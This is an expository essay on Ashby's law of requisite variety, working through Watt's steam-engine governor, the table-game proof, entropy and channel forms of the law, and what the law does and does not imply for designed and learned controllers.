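# Requisite variety and the limits of anticipating operating conditions in design

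## Regulators, disturbances and the question of what design can foresee

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved the law of requisite variety: to hold an outcome steady, a regulator needs enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. If it has too few then, given a condition on how disturbances and responses combine, some of the disturbance reaches the outcome, and no skill or good workmanship can prevent it. Safety researchers, particularly those who study aviation and other hazardous industries, use the law to argue that designers cannot prepare a machine for every condition it will meet, so people who can improvise must stay in a position to handle the rest. This conclusion also needs premises about designers, machines and people, which are much easier to dispute than the theorem, whose proof takes a few lines.

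### The governor on a steam engine

Most of the vocabulary applies to a single device, the centrifugal governor that James Watt put on his steam engines. Lardner's *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, a popular treatise of the mid-nineteenth century, gives the example of an engine that drives a cotton mill. When workers stop some of the spinning frames, the load on the engine falls and it speeds up. When they start the frames again, it slows down. A fiercer fire under the boiler also speeds up the engine by making more steam, even if every frame keeps running.

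Engine builders dealt with both problems by putting a throttle valve in the steam pipe. This was a thin round plate on a pivot, turned by a lever outside the pipe to set the steam supply anywhere from nearly full flow to none. At first an attendant worked the lever. According to Lardner, Watt soon concluded that he could not expect to find anyone vigilant and skilled enough to do this properly. He replaced the attendant with a mechanism that millwrights already used; the safety researcher Hollnagel (2024) dates this change to 1788.

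Two heavy balls hang on arms from an upright spindle, and a cord from the engine's main axle turns the spindle. If the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards. Their arms pull a sliding collar down the spindle, and a lever from the collar partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the collar rises and the valve opens.

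The *outcome* is what someone wants to keep steady, in this case the engine's speed. No outcome stays perfectly constant, so every such task has an *acceptable range*. *All About Engines*, another popular book, says that a governor would keep an engine built to run at 200 revolutions a minute between about 197½ and 202½, or within 1¼ per cent either way. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the outcome out of its acceptable range without a response. Stopping half the frames in the mill is a disturbance, but stopping one among hundreds may not be if the speed barely changes. The *regulator*, or controller, is whatever chooses the responses, in this case the valve positions. As Hollnagel points out, it can be a mechanism, a pilot, or an organisation such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. In Watt's engine, first a person and then a device did this job, which makes it a useful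 example for an argument about what people can do that devices cannot.

Some disturbances need no response. A steam engine's heavy flywheel resists sudden changes of speed, so a brief flutter in the steam supply dies away before the governor moves. The share of disturbance that the machine or its surroundings absorb in this way is called *buffering*.

How well does the governor do its job? The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), reduced the disturbances to changes in two quantities, the driving power P and the resistance R. He then considered a regulator that cuts the power, or adds to the resistance, in proportion to the error in speed. Once the engine settles, its speed is

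V + (P − R)/F

where V is the normal speed and F is the strength of the correction, meaning how much force the regulator brings to bear for each unit of error. Suppose a surplus of power leaves the engine running 4 revolutions a minute too fast. Doubling F halves the error to 2, which brings a 200-revolution engine back inside the range above. It does not bring the error to zero, because this kind of regulator produces a correction only while there is an error to correct. Maxwell placed Watt's governor among the devices that shrink a change of speed without abolishing it, and described other designs that return the engine to exactly its normal speed, so long as the change stays within the machine's working limits. He also warned that a builder cannot go on increasing the governing power for ever. Beyond some point the engine usually begins to jerk and oscillate, and the regulator has become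 a source of trouble itself.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby compared what a regulator faces with what it can do by measuring the *variety* of each. The variety of a set is the number of its distinguishable members, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits.

Suppose the mill has eight identical spinning frames, each either running or idle. An overseer who walks the floor can distinguish 256 patterns, or 8 bits. The engine responds only to the total load, which has nine possible values, from no frames running to all eight, or about 3.2 bits. So variety depends on who or what distinguishes the states. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with a semaphore whose two arms can each take eight positions. There are 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can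 distinguish only 36.

The boiler's steam level can also be low, normal or high at any load, so nine loads and three steam levels make 27 combinations. In bits, this multiplication becomes an addition, 3.2 plus 1.6, which is the main reason for using logarithms. Each combination of circumstances inside and outside the machine is an *operating condition*.

Responses also have variety. If the throttle plate could take only three positions, the regulator would have a variety of three. If the boiler is steady and each of the nine loads produces a different speed at any given valve position, even a perfect three-position regulator must let at least three different speeds appear (nine divided by three). This is acceptable if all three speeds lie between 197½ and 202½, but if one of them is 215, the regulator needs more positions. *Requisite variety* is the least variety of responses with which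 a regulator could keep the outcome within a given range. Watt's throttle moves smoothly through every position from open to shut, so the number of positions did not limit it.

Ashby also described the regulator's job as blocking the passage of variety from the disturbances to the outcome. He imagined choosing between two thermostatic water-baths by testing each for a day and reading the temperature records. The better bath is the one from whose record a reader could learn nothing about what happened around it. The same test works in the mill. A reader could work out when the workers stopped for dinner from a chart of a badly governed engine's speed, but a well-governed engine's chart would be nearly flat.

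### Ashby and cybernetics

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and, when he wrote the book, director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. He wrote it for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists, and assumed no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. He explained in the preface that his purpose throughout was to find the principles a doctor must follow to restore a sick patient, an organism "of fearful complexity", to normal function.

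The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the field Ashby was introducing, and in 1948 described it as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its practitioners wanted one set of concepts that would serve equally for a reflex, an automatic pilot and an economy. Ashby's version dealt with sets of possibilities. He asked what a machine could do and why it does only some of those things, whereas an engineer might ask what a particular machine will do next. This is why variety mattered so much to him, and why his law applies equally to the attendant at the valve and to the governor that replaced the attendant.

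This generality assumes that the problem has already been specified. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats four things as given before the work of regulation starts: the outcome that matters, its acceptable range, the disturbances, and how disturbances and responses together produce outcomes. The task is then to find a regulator that fits. Designers seldom receive a complete list of disturbances. Someone has to draw it up from past experience and imagination, before the machine has been exposed to most of the conditions it will face.

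### What a designer can foresee

The list was easy to draw up for the governor. Hollnagel attributes this to the steam engine being strictly deterministic, which seems a little too strong, since no one in the engine house could predict when a worker on another floor would stop a frame. It helped Watt more that the disturbances were few in kind and all changed the engine's speed. An idle frame and a fierce fire both make the engine run faster, and closing the valve a little corrects either. The designer did not need to foresee the particular cause or build anything to tell causes apart.

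A steam engine's governor has a *design envelope*, the set of operating conditions for which its maker designed and tested it. Suppose the cord that turns the spindle breaks. The spindle stops and the balls sink, just as they would if the engine were running slow, so the linkage opens the valve wide. The engine gets more steam than it needs and races. Each part of the linkage moves as its maker intended, but the governor has no adequate response to a broken cord. Conditions like this make up a design's *residual variety*, the conditions its controller cannot handle.

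An attendant who hears the engine racing might shut off the steam by hand, or find a way to slow the engine by loading it. If he works this out on the spot, he is showing *adaptation*, which means forming a response during operation that nobody prepared beforehand. If he follows a printed instruction for broken cords, he is carrying out a prepared response, and it was the writer of the instruction who foresaw the failure. The governor moves all day but never adapts in this sense, because the weight of its balls and the lengths of its levers fixed the valve position for every speed when it was built.

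An airliner contains regulators similar to Watt's. Ashby described the automatic pilot as a device that keeps yaw, pitch and roll within limits against gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers moving about the cabin, which is a governor's task in three variables instead of one. For a whole flight, however, the outcome includes a safe landing, and the operating conditions include the weather along the route, other traffic, a closed runway, a failed sensor, a repair made last month, and what the crew know about any of these. These conditions occur together, and a response that suits each of two faults separately may be wrong when both occur. They also change during the aircraft's working life as its owners replace equipment, open routes and revise procedures. Conditions at a power plant change in similar ways. Demand rises and falls, parts wear, some equipment is always out of service for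 maintenance, and after twenty years the plant no longer quite matches the original drawings.

Ashby's scheme still holds as mathematics, because a disturbance in his sense can have any number of components. In his example of a railway signalman, the disturbance is the entire pattern of trains approaching the signalman's section. The difficulty is listing those components. Hollnagel writes that for today's socio-technical systems the requisite variety is huge, and so is the number of things that can go wrong. He also explains the law in everyday terms, saying that control will be lost if something happens that the regulator cannot recognise or cannot respond to.

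This leads to the safety argument, which we can call the residual-variety argument. A complex system will meet conditions its designers did not prepare for. Because the designed controller's responses are fixed, it cannot stop disturbances in those conditions from affecting the outcome. People are the only available source of new responses during operation, so whoever builds or runs the system must keep them able to act.

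### Controllers that nobody wrote out

The argument fits the governor well, as it does any program whose author wrote a rule for each situation they thought of. It fits less obviously when the controller is a *learned controller*, one whose responses come from training on data or in simulation. Its developers choose a supply of examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the controller until it scores well. They do not decide what it should do in each operating condition. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs.

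A throttle controller trained on a million simulated engines with different loads, fires, worn bearings and broken cords might keep the speed steady under a combination that no simulation contained and no engineer ever thought of. The argument's first premise would then need restating, because a machine could be prepared for conditions its designers had not foreseen. But the controller might also move the valve just as smoothly in the new condition and be wrong. Some controllers also keep changing their responses while they operate, which challenges the claim that designed responses are fixed. If those changes amount to adaptation, people are no longer the only available source of new responses.

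It is not obvious in advance how much broad training weakens the argument. It might shrink the residual variety until it hardly matters. Or it might leave a residual that is smaller but harder to find, because a learned controller has no list of rules that an engineer could check for a missing entry.

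## The law of requisite variety and its proof

To argue about how much residual variety a controller leaves, we need a way to count it. In chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby provides one by describing a two-player game instead of machines or organisms.

### The table game

The game has two players, a regulator and a disturber, who stands for everything that could upset the outcome. Both can see a table whose rows are the disturber's moves and whose columns are the regulator's. The disturber picks a row, and the regulator sees that choice before picking a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is the target.

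These rules favour the regulator, which moves second and knows both the disturbance and the outcome each response would produce. Real regulators rarely have all these advantages, so a limit that holds in the game also holds for them.

Whether the regulator can force a given outcome depends on the table. Ashby's first example has three rows and three columns, and each of three letters appears once in every row, so the regulator can force any of them. His next example has five rows and four columns. There the regulator can always get A, cannot get B if the disturber plays the third row, and can never get C because it isn't in the table.

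Little of interest is true of all possible tables, so Ashby kept only those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table, a regulator that sticks to one response gets a different outcome for every disturbance. To get the same outcome again, it has to change its response. His example has nine disturbances and three responses. Here it is with his last column moved to the front and the columns relabelled α, β and γ:

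| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | F | F |
| 2 | F | K | E |
| 3 | A | M | K |
| 4 | B | B | B |
| 5 | C | C | Q |
| 6 | M | H | H |
| 7 | D | J | D |
| 8 | J | A | P |
| 9 | H | L | N |

The regulator must choose one response to each disturbance. With these labels, in Ashby's sample strategy, the regulator responds to disturbance 1 with α, 2 with β and 3 with γ, and all three produce K. Disturbance 4 produces B whatever the regulator does, so a second outcome is unavoidable.

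### The proof

Any given outcome, say K, appears at most once in each column. So among the disturbances that the regulator answers with α, at most one can give K, and the same is true of β and γ. The regulator can therefore turn at most three disturbances into any single outcome, so any strategy must produce at least three different outcomes over the nine disturbances.

Nothing here depends on the numbers nine and three. With r disturbances and c responses, one outcome can take in at most c disturbances, so n outcomes can take in at most n × c. Every disturbance has to end in some outcome, which means that n × c is at least r, and therefore

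n ≥ r/c

Because n is a whole number, any fraction rounds up, so ten disturbances and three responses give at least four outcomes. Ashby reached the same result by marking one letter in each row, using a new column each time until the columns ran out. The theorem also explains why the mill engine, with nine loads and a three-position throttle, had to have at least three speeds.

The theorem gives a minimum number of outcomes, but the regulator may not be able to reach it in a particular table. In Ashby's table, the best strategy produces five outcomes (B, C, H, J and K), although the minimum is three. No strategy can do better, because no two of disturbances 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each of them must end in a different outcome.

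### The same law in bits

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all in bits, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Each bit of variety in a regulator's responses can remove at most one bit of variety from the outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". In the example, nine disturbances have 3.17 bits of variety and three responses have 1.58, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58. A regulator that always makes the same move removes no variety, and one with two moves can at best halve the number of outcomes.

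He admitted that in simple cases the law is hardly worth stating. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, and wants all the negatives equally dense and sharp, the camera must have at least twenty settings. He expected the law to be more useful in systems too large for anyone to judge by intuition whether there are enough responses.

### When some disturbances are more common than others

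Counting gives a disturbance that arrives every hour the same weight as one that arrives once a century. *Entropy*, a measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced for messages, takes frequency into account. If a variable X takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy equals the logarithm of the number of values when all are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. Suppose the mill runs at full load 92 per cent of the time and spends 1 per cent at each of the eight other loads. The entropy of the load is then only 0.64 bits, although the variety of the nine loads is still 3.17 bits. The counting form remains useful for safety, because a rare condition adds little to the entropy but may still destroy the machine.

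Ashby proved the law again in terms of entropy, for disturbances that keep arriving. Let E be the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response for someone who knows the disturbance. The rule against repeats in a column becomes the condition that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

The joint uncertainty of the disturbance and the response is the same whichever of them we count first, so

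H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, putting H(E|R) in place of the last term can only make the right-hand side larger:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty of the response and the outcome. A joint uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the separate ones, so it is at most H(R) + H(E). Hence

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

and moving H(R) across gives

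H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The 1999 online edition of the book has a misprint in the last line of the derivation, where the middle term appears as the uncertainty of E given D. The steps before it lead to H(R|D), and *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) gives the formula in that form.

The extra term, H(R|D), removes the part of the regulator's variety that is unrelated to the disturbance. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and a regulator uses four responses equally often (2 bits). If the disturbance determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the outcome's entropy could fall to 1 bit. If the regulator instead picks each response at random, with equal probability, H(R|D) is 2 bits and the minimum rises back to 3 bits, even though the responses are just as varied. Girolami and colleagues note that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information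 between regulator and disturbance, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Only this part of the regulator's variety can lower the outcome's minimum entropy.

*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes H(R|D) as the lack of requisite knowledge, meaning knowledge of which action suits which disturbance. This seems to overstate what H(R|D) measures, because a regulator that reliably chooses the wrong response to every disturbance also has an H(R|D) of zero. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) built controllers that had identical information profiles but opposite results on a simple two-valued task. They also stated that successful regulation needs information only when the challenges are unpredictable, require different responses, and have no other causal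 route to the output. The requirement for different responses serves the same purpose as Ashby's rule against repeats.

### When one response serves several conditions

Ashby's five-row table does not follow the rule that no column may repeat an outcome. Response γ produces A for four of the five disturbances, so the regulator needs a different response only for the fifth. Two responses are therefore enough to produce A for all five disturbances, whereas a table that followed the rule would require five.

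Outcomes can repeat because the world absorbs the difference between two disturbances. Ashby's extremes of defence were a tortoise, whose shell reduces bites and blows to almost nothing, and a fencer without armour, who must meet each thrust with its own parry. The flywheel on a steam engine is closer to the shell. Outcomes can also repeat because one response suits several conditions, as closing the throttle does for idle frames and fierce fires.

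To allow for both, Ashby let an outcome appear k times in a column instead of once. Each response can then turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, so c responses can turn up to c × k of them into it. The theorem becomes

n ≥ r/(c × k)

or, in bits,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log k

The entropy form changes in the same way, with a constant for buffering subtracted from the right-hand side.

People often leave out this allowance and say that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn reject that version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements. It still copes with many kinds of food and poison, because blind wandering normally brings it somewhere favourable.

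The stricter version is still in use. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives the inequality without an allowance for buffering and takes it to mean that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. This is correct only if no response works for two of those states. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) deals with the problem by merging environmental states that do not need different responses before counting them. The requirement for at least as many responses as states then holds, because the merging already makes the allowance that k would make. Both k and merging require someone to judge which conditions are alike. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) remarks that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted.

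### How many conditions a controller can cover

As stated so far, the law limits the number of different outcomes, but the residual-variety argument requires the number of operating conditions that lead to acceptable outcomes. An engine that runs at 150 revolutions a minute under every load has no variety in its outcome, but it does not meet the needs of a mill that requires 200. Girolami and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging control by entropy alone, since entropy does not distinguish one definite state from another.

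The proof above needs only a small change. Suppose m of the possible outcomes are acceptable. Each of them can take in at most c × k conditions, by the same count as before. All of them together can therefore take in at most

c × m × k

conditions. If there are r conditions and r is larger than this, at least r − c × m × k of them end badly whatever the regulator does. We can call this the *coverage bound*.

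In the nine-row table, with a single target and no repeats, the regulator can counter at most three of the nine disturbances. It reaches this bound when the target is K, but when the target is B it succeeds only against disturbance 4, far below the bound.

Now take a controller with 50 responses that faces 1,000 operating conditions and has one acceptable outcome. The result depends heavily on k:

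| k (most conditions that one response can bring to the acceptable outcome) | Most conditions covered | Fewest conditions left over | Fewest responses that could cover all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

The logarithmic form gives the same result. For k = 10 it gives 9.97 − 5.64 − 3.32, or 1 bit, which means at least two different outcomes, only one of which is acceptable.

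In the bottom row, where k is 20, the bound no longer rules out full coverage, but it does not guarantee it. Many of the 50 responses may suit the same few hundred conditions, while none suits the remaining conditions.

It is also easy to set c too low, because a response in Ashby's game is everything the regulator does about one disturbance and can have many parts. A panel of ten two-position switches has 1,024 combinations, and a controller that makes one two-way choice per second has more than a million possible sequences after twenty seconds. Fifty is small by comparison, although most of the combinations on a real panel would be useless or dangerous.

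Of the four numbers, k is probably the hardest to find. An engineer can read the available responses off a drawing, and the acceptable outcomes should be in the specification. To find k, the engineer would have to know what outcome each response produces under every condition, including conditions nobody has listed. Designers can sometimes increase k deliberately, for example by fitting a heavier flywheel, and training a controller on broad data may also increase it.

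### The regulator as a communication channel

Ashby also stated the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for information. He took the comparison from the tenth theorem in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which concerns correcting errors in a noisy message.

Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Noise flips one digit in a hundred on average. An observer who sees both the digits sent and those received reports the errors to the receiver over a separate correction channel. Only about ten digits a second are wrong, but identifying them among the thousand takes 81 bits a second. By the theorem, a correction channel with this capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and a channel with less capacity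 cannot.

The proof that less capacity is not enough looks much like Ashby's. If x is the message sent, y the message received and z the correction signal, then

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z)

The uncertainty that remains after correction is at least the uncertainty the noise caused minus the information in the correction signal. Ashby compares the noise to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. In this comparison, the message has zero entropy because a regulator's task is to deliver the same outcome every time.

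Ashby's law matches only the negative half of Shannon's theorem, that too little capacity makes full correction impossible. Shannon also proved that enough capacity makes it possible, because a receiver who knows which binary digit is wrong can always correct it. A regulator has no such guarantee. Disturbance 4 in the nine-row table leads to B under every response, so if the target is any other outcome, even perfect information about the disturbance does not help the regulator reach it. This difference matters for safety, but *What is a Systems Approach?* calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem, Girolami and colleagues call it a generalisation, and neither description reflects the difference.

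A regulator is a channel that takes in information and sends out a response, and regulation can fail at either end. Ashby's examples include a driver who cannot see clearly through a wet windscreen and a ship whose rudder has stuck. He also set an exercise about a general whose opponent has ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million. Even if the general knew everything, dictating orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours would send out only 360,000 bits, so complete regulation would still be impossible.

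The law can also be used to infer an upper limit on disturbances from the capacity of a regulator that copes with them. In another of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together these controls carry about 6.3 bits a second. Since experience shows that they are normally enough, the gusts, traffic and shoals that need a response normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

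Watt's governor shares a further limitation with thermostats. It gets no direct information about the load and responds only once the engine's speed has changed. Ashby showed that a regulator of this kind cannot be perfect. The more steadily it holds the speed, the less information the speed carries about the load, so a regulator that held the speed perfectly constant would get no information about the load at all. This is another way to understand the error that remains in Maxwell's formula for the governor. Even designs that return an engine to exactly its normal speed must first let the speed change.

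Touchette and Lloyd later compared a controller that observes the system with the best controller that acts without observing it. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they proved that the extra reduction in entropy from observing cannot exceed the information the controller gathers. The result also appears in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. In one of their examples, a controller can either leave a single binary digit alone or flip it. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it blindly leaves it just as uncertain. A controller that reads the digit first can always turn it into 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

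Some systems also lose entropy without any observation, because many of their starting states lead to the same end state under a fixed action. Touchette and Lloyd attribute this loss to the blind controller. The loss plays much the same role as buffering in Ashby's version.

### Why the law "owes nothing to experiment"

Ashby concluded that no experiment could refute the law, because it only rules out certain arrangements of letters in a rectangular table. He compared it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square but three cannot. If the law is stated in the form "no machine can ...", no new device or circuit will overthrow it. This includes a controller whose responses come from training, provided the table meets the conditions of the proof.

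The tables come from experiments or from calculation. For example, an engineer has to test, or calculate from physics, whether a half-closed valve keeps an engine within its range at low load. The theorem limits what any strategy can achieve with the resulting table, so if the table is wrong, the limit may be wrong too.

Ashby's application of the law to Hitler shows the difference between the theorem and the assumptions made in applying it. According to Ashby, the law put Hitler's power as a regulator at exactly "1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that his control over Germany was total. Ashby added that the future would have to test whether his claim was true. The theorem needs no such test, but Ashby also assumed that a single man's capacity is the right figure for a dictator with ministries and police forces acting on his orders, and that assumption needs testing.

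The same is true of the controller with 50 responses and 1,000 conditions. Once r, c, m and k are fixed, the coverage bound follows by arithmetic, and no evidence about aircraft, power plants or software can change it. Anyone who doubts that a real controller leaves 500 conditions uncovered has to challenge one of those numbers or show that the situation does not fit the table.

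## What the law does not say

People who apply the law often choose the numbers in the coverage bound carelessly, or attribute claims to the law that its proof does not support. Most of these mistakes make the case against designed controllers look stronger than it is. One instead makes it too easy to believe that adding responses will fix a controller.

### Which disturbances count as different

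The law concerns disturbances that need different responses, and a long list of situations may contain few of those. A machine with a limited number of responses therefore need not fail just because the world can present it with endlessly many situations. Heylighen and Joslyn come close to arguing that it must fail when they advise, on Principia Cybernetica Web, always maximising a system's internal variety because the perturbations it might meet are unlimited.

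In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects a guest but does not know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three possible guests, since sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C and gin suits Mrs B, while the whisky is a third response that suits none of them.

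In *What is a Systems Approach?*, Ryan treats two disturbances as one if the same response works against both, and warns that real applications of the law are valid only if the analyst counts disturbances this way. This is demanding because the analyst must already know which responses work against which disturbances.

The count also depends on how precise the outcome has to be. Suppose a house loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and winter temperatures range from −10 to 14 °C. A heater set to 2,900 watts keeps the house 29 degrees warmer than outdoors. If the owner wants the house between 19 and 21 °C, that setting works when the outdoor temperature is between −10 and −8 °C. Each setting covers a two-degree band like this one, so the heater needs twelve settings to cover the 24-degree range. If the owner will accept anything from 17 to 23 °C, it needs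 only four. The precision of the outdoor thermometer doesn't change these numbers, even though one that reads in whole degrees can show 25 different temperatures over this range and one that reads in tenths can show 241.

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes a similar point with raindrops. A large surface does not have to respond to each drop, but a system must respond to large impacts to survive, and the paper criticizes Ashby's law for not distinguishing between the two. This criticism applies to the plain version of the law, but it is a little unfair to Ashby. His allowance for repeated outcomes covers the raindrops, because thousands of patterns of rain on a roof have the same outcome, a dry room beneath it.

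The number of possible states does not by itself determine how many responses a controller needs. A plant with 100 valves, each open or shut, has about 10³⁰ configurations, but its controller might need only a few dozen responses. A few dozen might also be too few, because some configuration may need a response of its own.

### Short rules and long lists

A controller also does not need an entry for every disturbance it can handle. For example, the house could have a 4-kilowatt heater with only an on-off switch, and a thermostat that checks the temperature once a minute. The thermostat switches the heater on if the house is below 20 °C and off otherwise. If each kilowatt-hour of heat gained or lost changes the temperature by one degree, the thermostat keeps the house within about a tenth of a degree of 20 °C throughout the winter.

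When it is 0 °C outside, the house loses 2 kilowatts and the heater runs half the time. If an open window raises the heat loss by half, the heater runs three-quarters of the time. If the window is shut and ten guests arrive, each giving off 100 watts, it runs a quarter of the time. One rule deals with both the window and the guests, though the designer listed neither, much as Watt's governor dealt with both idle machines and hotter fires.

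A thermostat can give a house the twelve heat settings it needs by switching a two-position heater on or off, without breaking the law of requisite variety. It sets the switch once a minute, so the heater can run for any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60 each hour, which gives 61 different amounts of heat. The law limits what a regulator can achieve with the responses it produces, but does not require the program that produces them to be any particular length.

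Ashby called a device of this kind an *error-controlled regulator* and devoted most of the rest of his book to it. Like Watt's governor, it responds only after a disturbance has begun to change the outcome, so it cannot regulate perfectly. Ashby pointed out that it often does not need to. When harm is gradual, the regulator can use information from small errors to prevent large ones. For example, an animal short of water passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies, and can reverse the process at any stage by drinking.

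Feedback is of little use against disturbances that do all their harm at once. A mouse cannot learn about cats through feedback, because its first error would probably kill it. It has to react to the cat's approach, so something in the mouse must already connect the sight or smell of a cat with danger.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They preferred regulators that respond to causes, and gave the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. A separate mechanism in the brain produces heat only after the blood has cooled, and ordinarily serves as a reserve. The reserve may be more valuable in unforeseen conditions, however, because it responds to any fall in blood temperature,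 while the skin detects one cause of cooling.

A feedback rule covers unlisted disturbances only if they show up in what it measures and its usual correction counteracts them. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the heater stays off while the house gets cold. The broken cord on Watt's governor caused the same kind of failure. In a heatwave the thermostat measures the temperature correctly, but the house still gets too hot because the thermostat can only turn the heater on or off.

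The information a controller gathers also limits what feedback can do. Touchette and Lloyd showed that for each bit it gathers, a controller can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best action taken without measurement would remove. Each reading of the thermostat has two possible values, below 20 or not, so it provides at most one bit.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* applies this to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If uncertainty about the system's position doubles at every step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. A controller that measures too coarsely or too rarely will lose track of the system, however elaborate its program.

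Heylighen and Joslyn's bacterium is another simple regulator that acts repeatedly, choosing between only two actions. They also use it to object to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. They argue that variety can fall by itself because some changes happen readily in one direction and rarely in reverse. This objection applies to the slogan but not to the theorem with its allowance for buffering, which covers such falls. The example also fits poorly with their advice to maximise internal variety, since the bacterium manages with hardly any.

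### Fit, timing and force

*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states that a variety of actions is not enough for control, because the system must also be able to select an appropriate one, and that more variety makes the selection harder. If only one of a controller's 50 actions suits the present condition, a random choice succeeds one time in 50. Adding 450 unsuitable actions lowers that to one time in 500.

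In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a system could do, its *intrinsic variety*, and what it will actually do in operation, its *effective variety*. A heater may be powerful enough for any winter, but the extra power is useless if the installer has configured it never to run at full power. They hold that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. Effective variety is the right measure for judging a particular controller, since a response it never gives cannot counter anything. Intrinsic variety is also useful because it limits what any controller built with the same equipment could do.

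Rules can widen the gap between the two figures. Chin and colleagues point out that when an organisation makes its parts work towards the same goals, it usually restricts what each part can do. For example, fixed routes make a delivery company's drivers easier to coordinate but leave them fewer ways around a closed road.

Even effective variety is not enough. A thermostat wired backwards still has two responses and uses both, but it heats a warm house and lets a cold one cool.

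Timing matters as well. Chin and colleagues describe a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, and say it lacks *temporal variety*. A much shorter delay is enough to make the thermostat in our house fail. If it checks every two hours instead of every minute, the indoor temperature swings between about 18 and 22 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors, exceeding the range of 19 to 21 °C in both directions.

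Their example of a heating system in a blizzard concerns force, so the word "variety" is misleading here. At −25 °C outdoors, our house would need 4.5 kilowatts to stay at 20. The heater can supply only 4, so it runs continuously and the house settles at 15. A heater with a thousand settings but the same 4-kilowatt maximum would give the controller 500 times as many positions, and the house would still settle at 15. A 6-kilowatt heater with only an on-off switch can keep the house at about 20. In Ashby's table, the two heaters differ in the outcomes under their responses, which counting the columns would not reveal.

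### Variety at the right scale

Force often comes from many parts acting together, and parts that act together cannot also act independently. Ten people who can each either pull on a rope or rest have 1,024 possible patterns of action. If they have to move a cart that is too heavy for nine, only the pattern in which all ten pull will move it.

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, illustrate this trade-off with the human body. Many muscle fibres contract together to move a limb, which produces strong movements but leaves each fibre little independence. Immune cells act largely on their own, so they can respond in many different ways to threats far too small for a muscle to deal with, such as bacteria. They cannot produce the large movements needed to catch a baseball. Norman and Bar-Yam also compare special forces to an immune system for global civilisation, which is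 a much looser use of the idea.

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* turns the trade-off into a multiscale version of the law. It measures variety separately at each scale, where scale means roughly how many parts act together. To match its environment, a system must have at least as much variety as the environment at every scale, so a surplus at one scale cannot make up for a shortage at another. For example, an army of ants without coordination may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object.

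The variety of the separate parts determines the system's total variety, summed across all scales. If our ten people act independently, and each is as likely to pull as to rest, they have 10 bits of variety at the scale of one person and none at larger scales. If they always act together, they have 1 bit at every scale from one person to ten, which also adds up to 10 bits.

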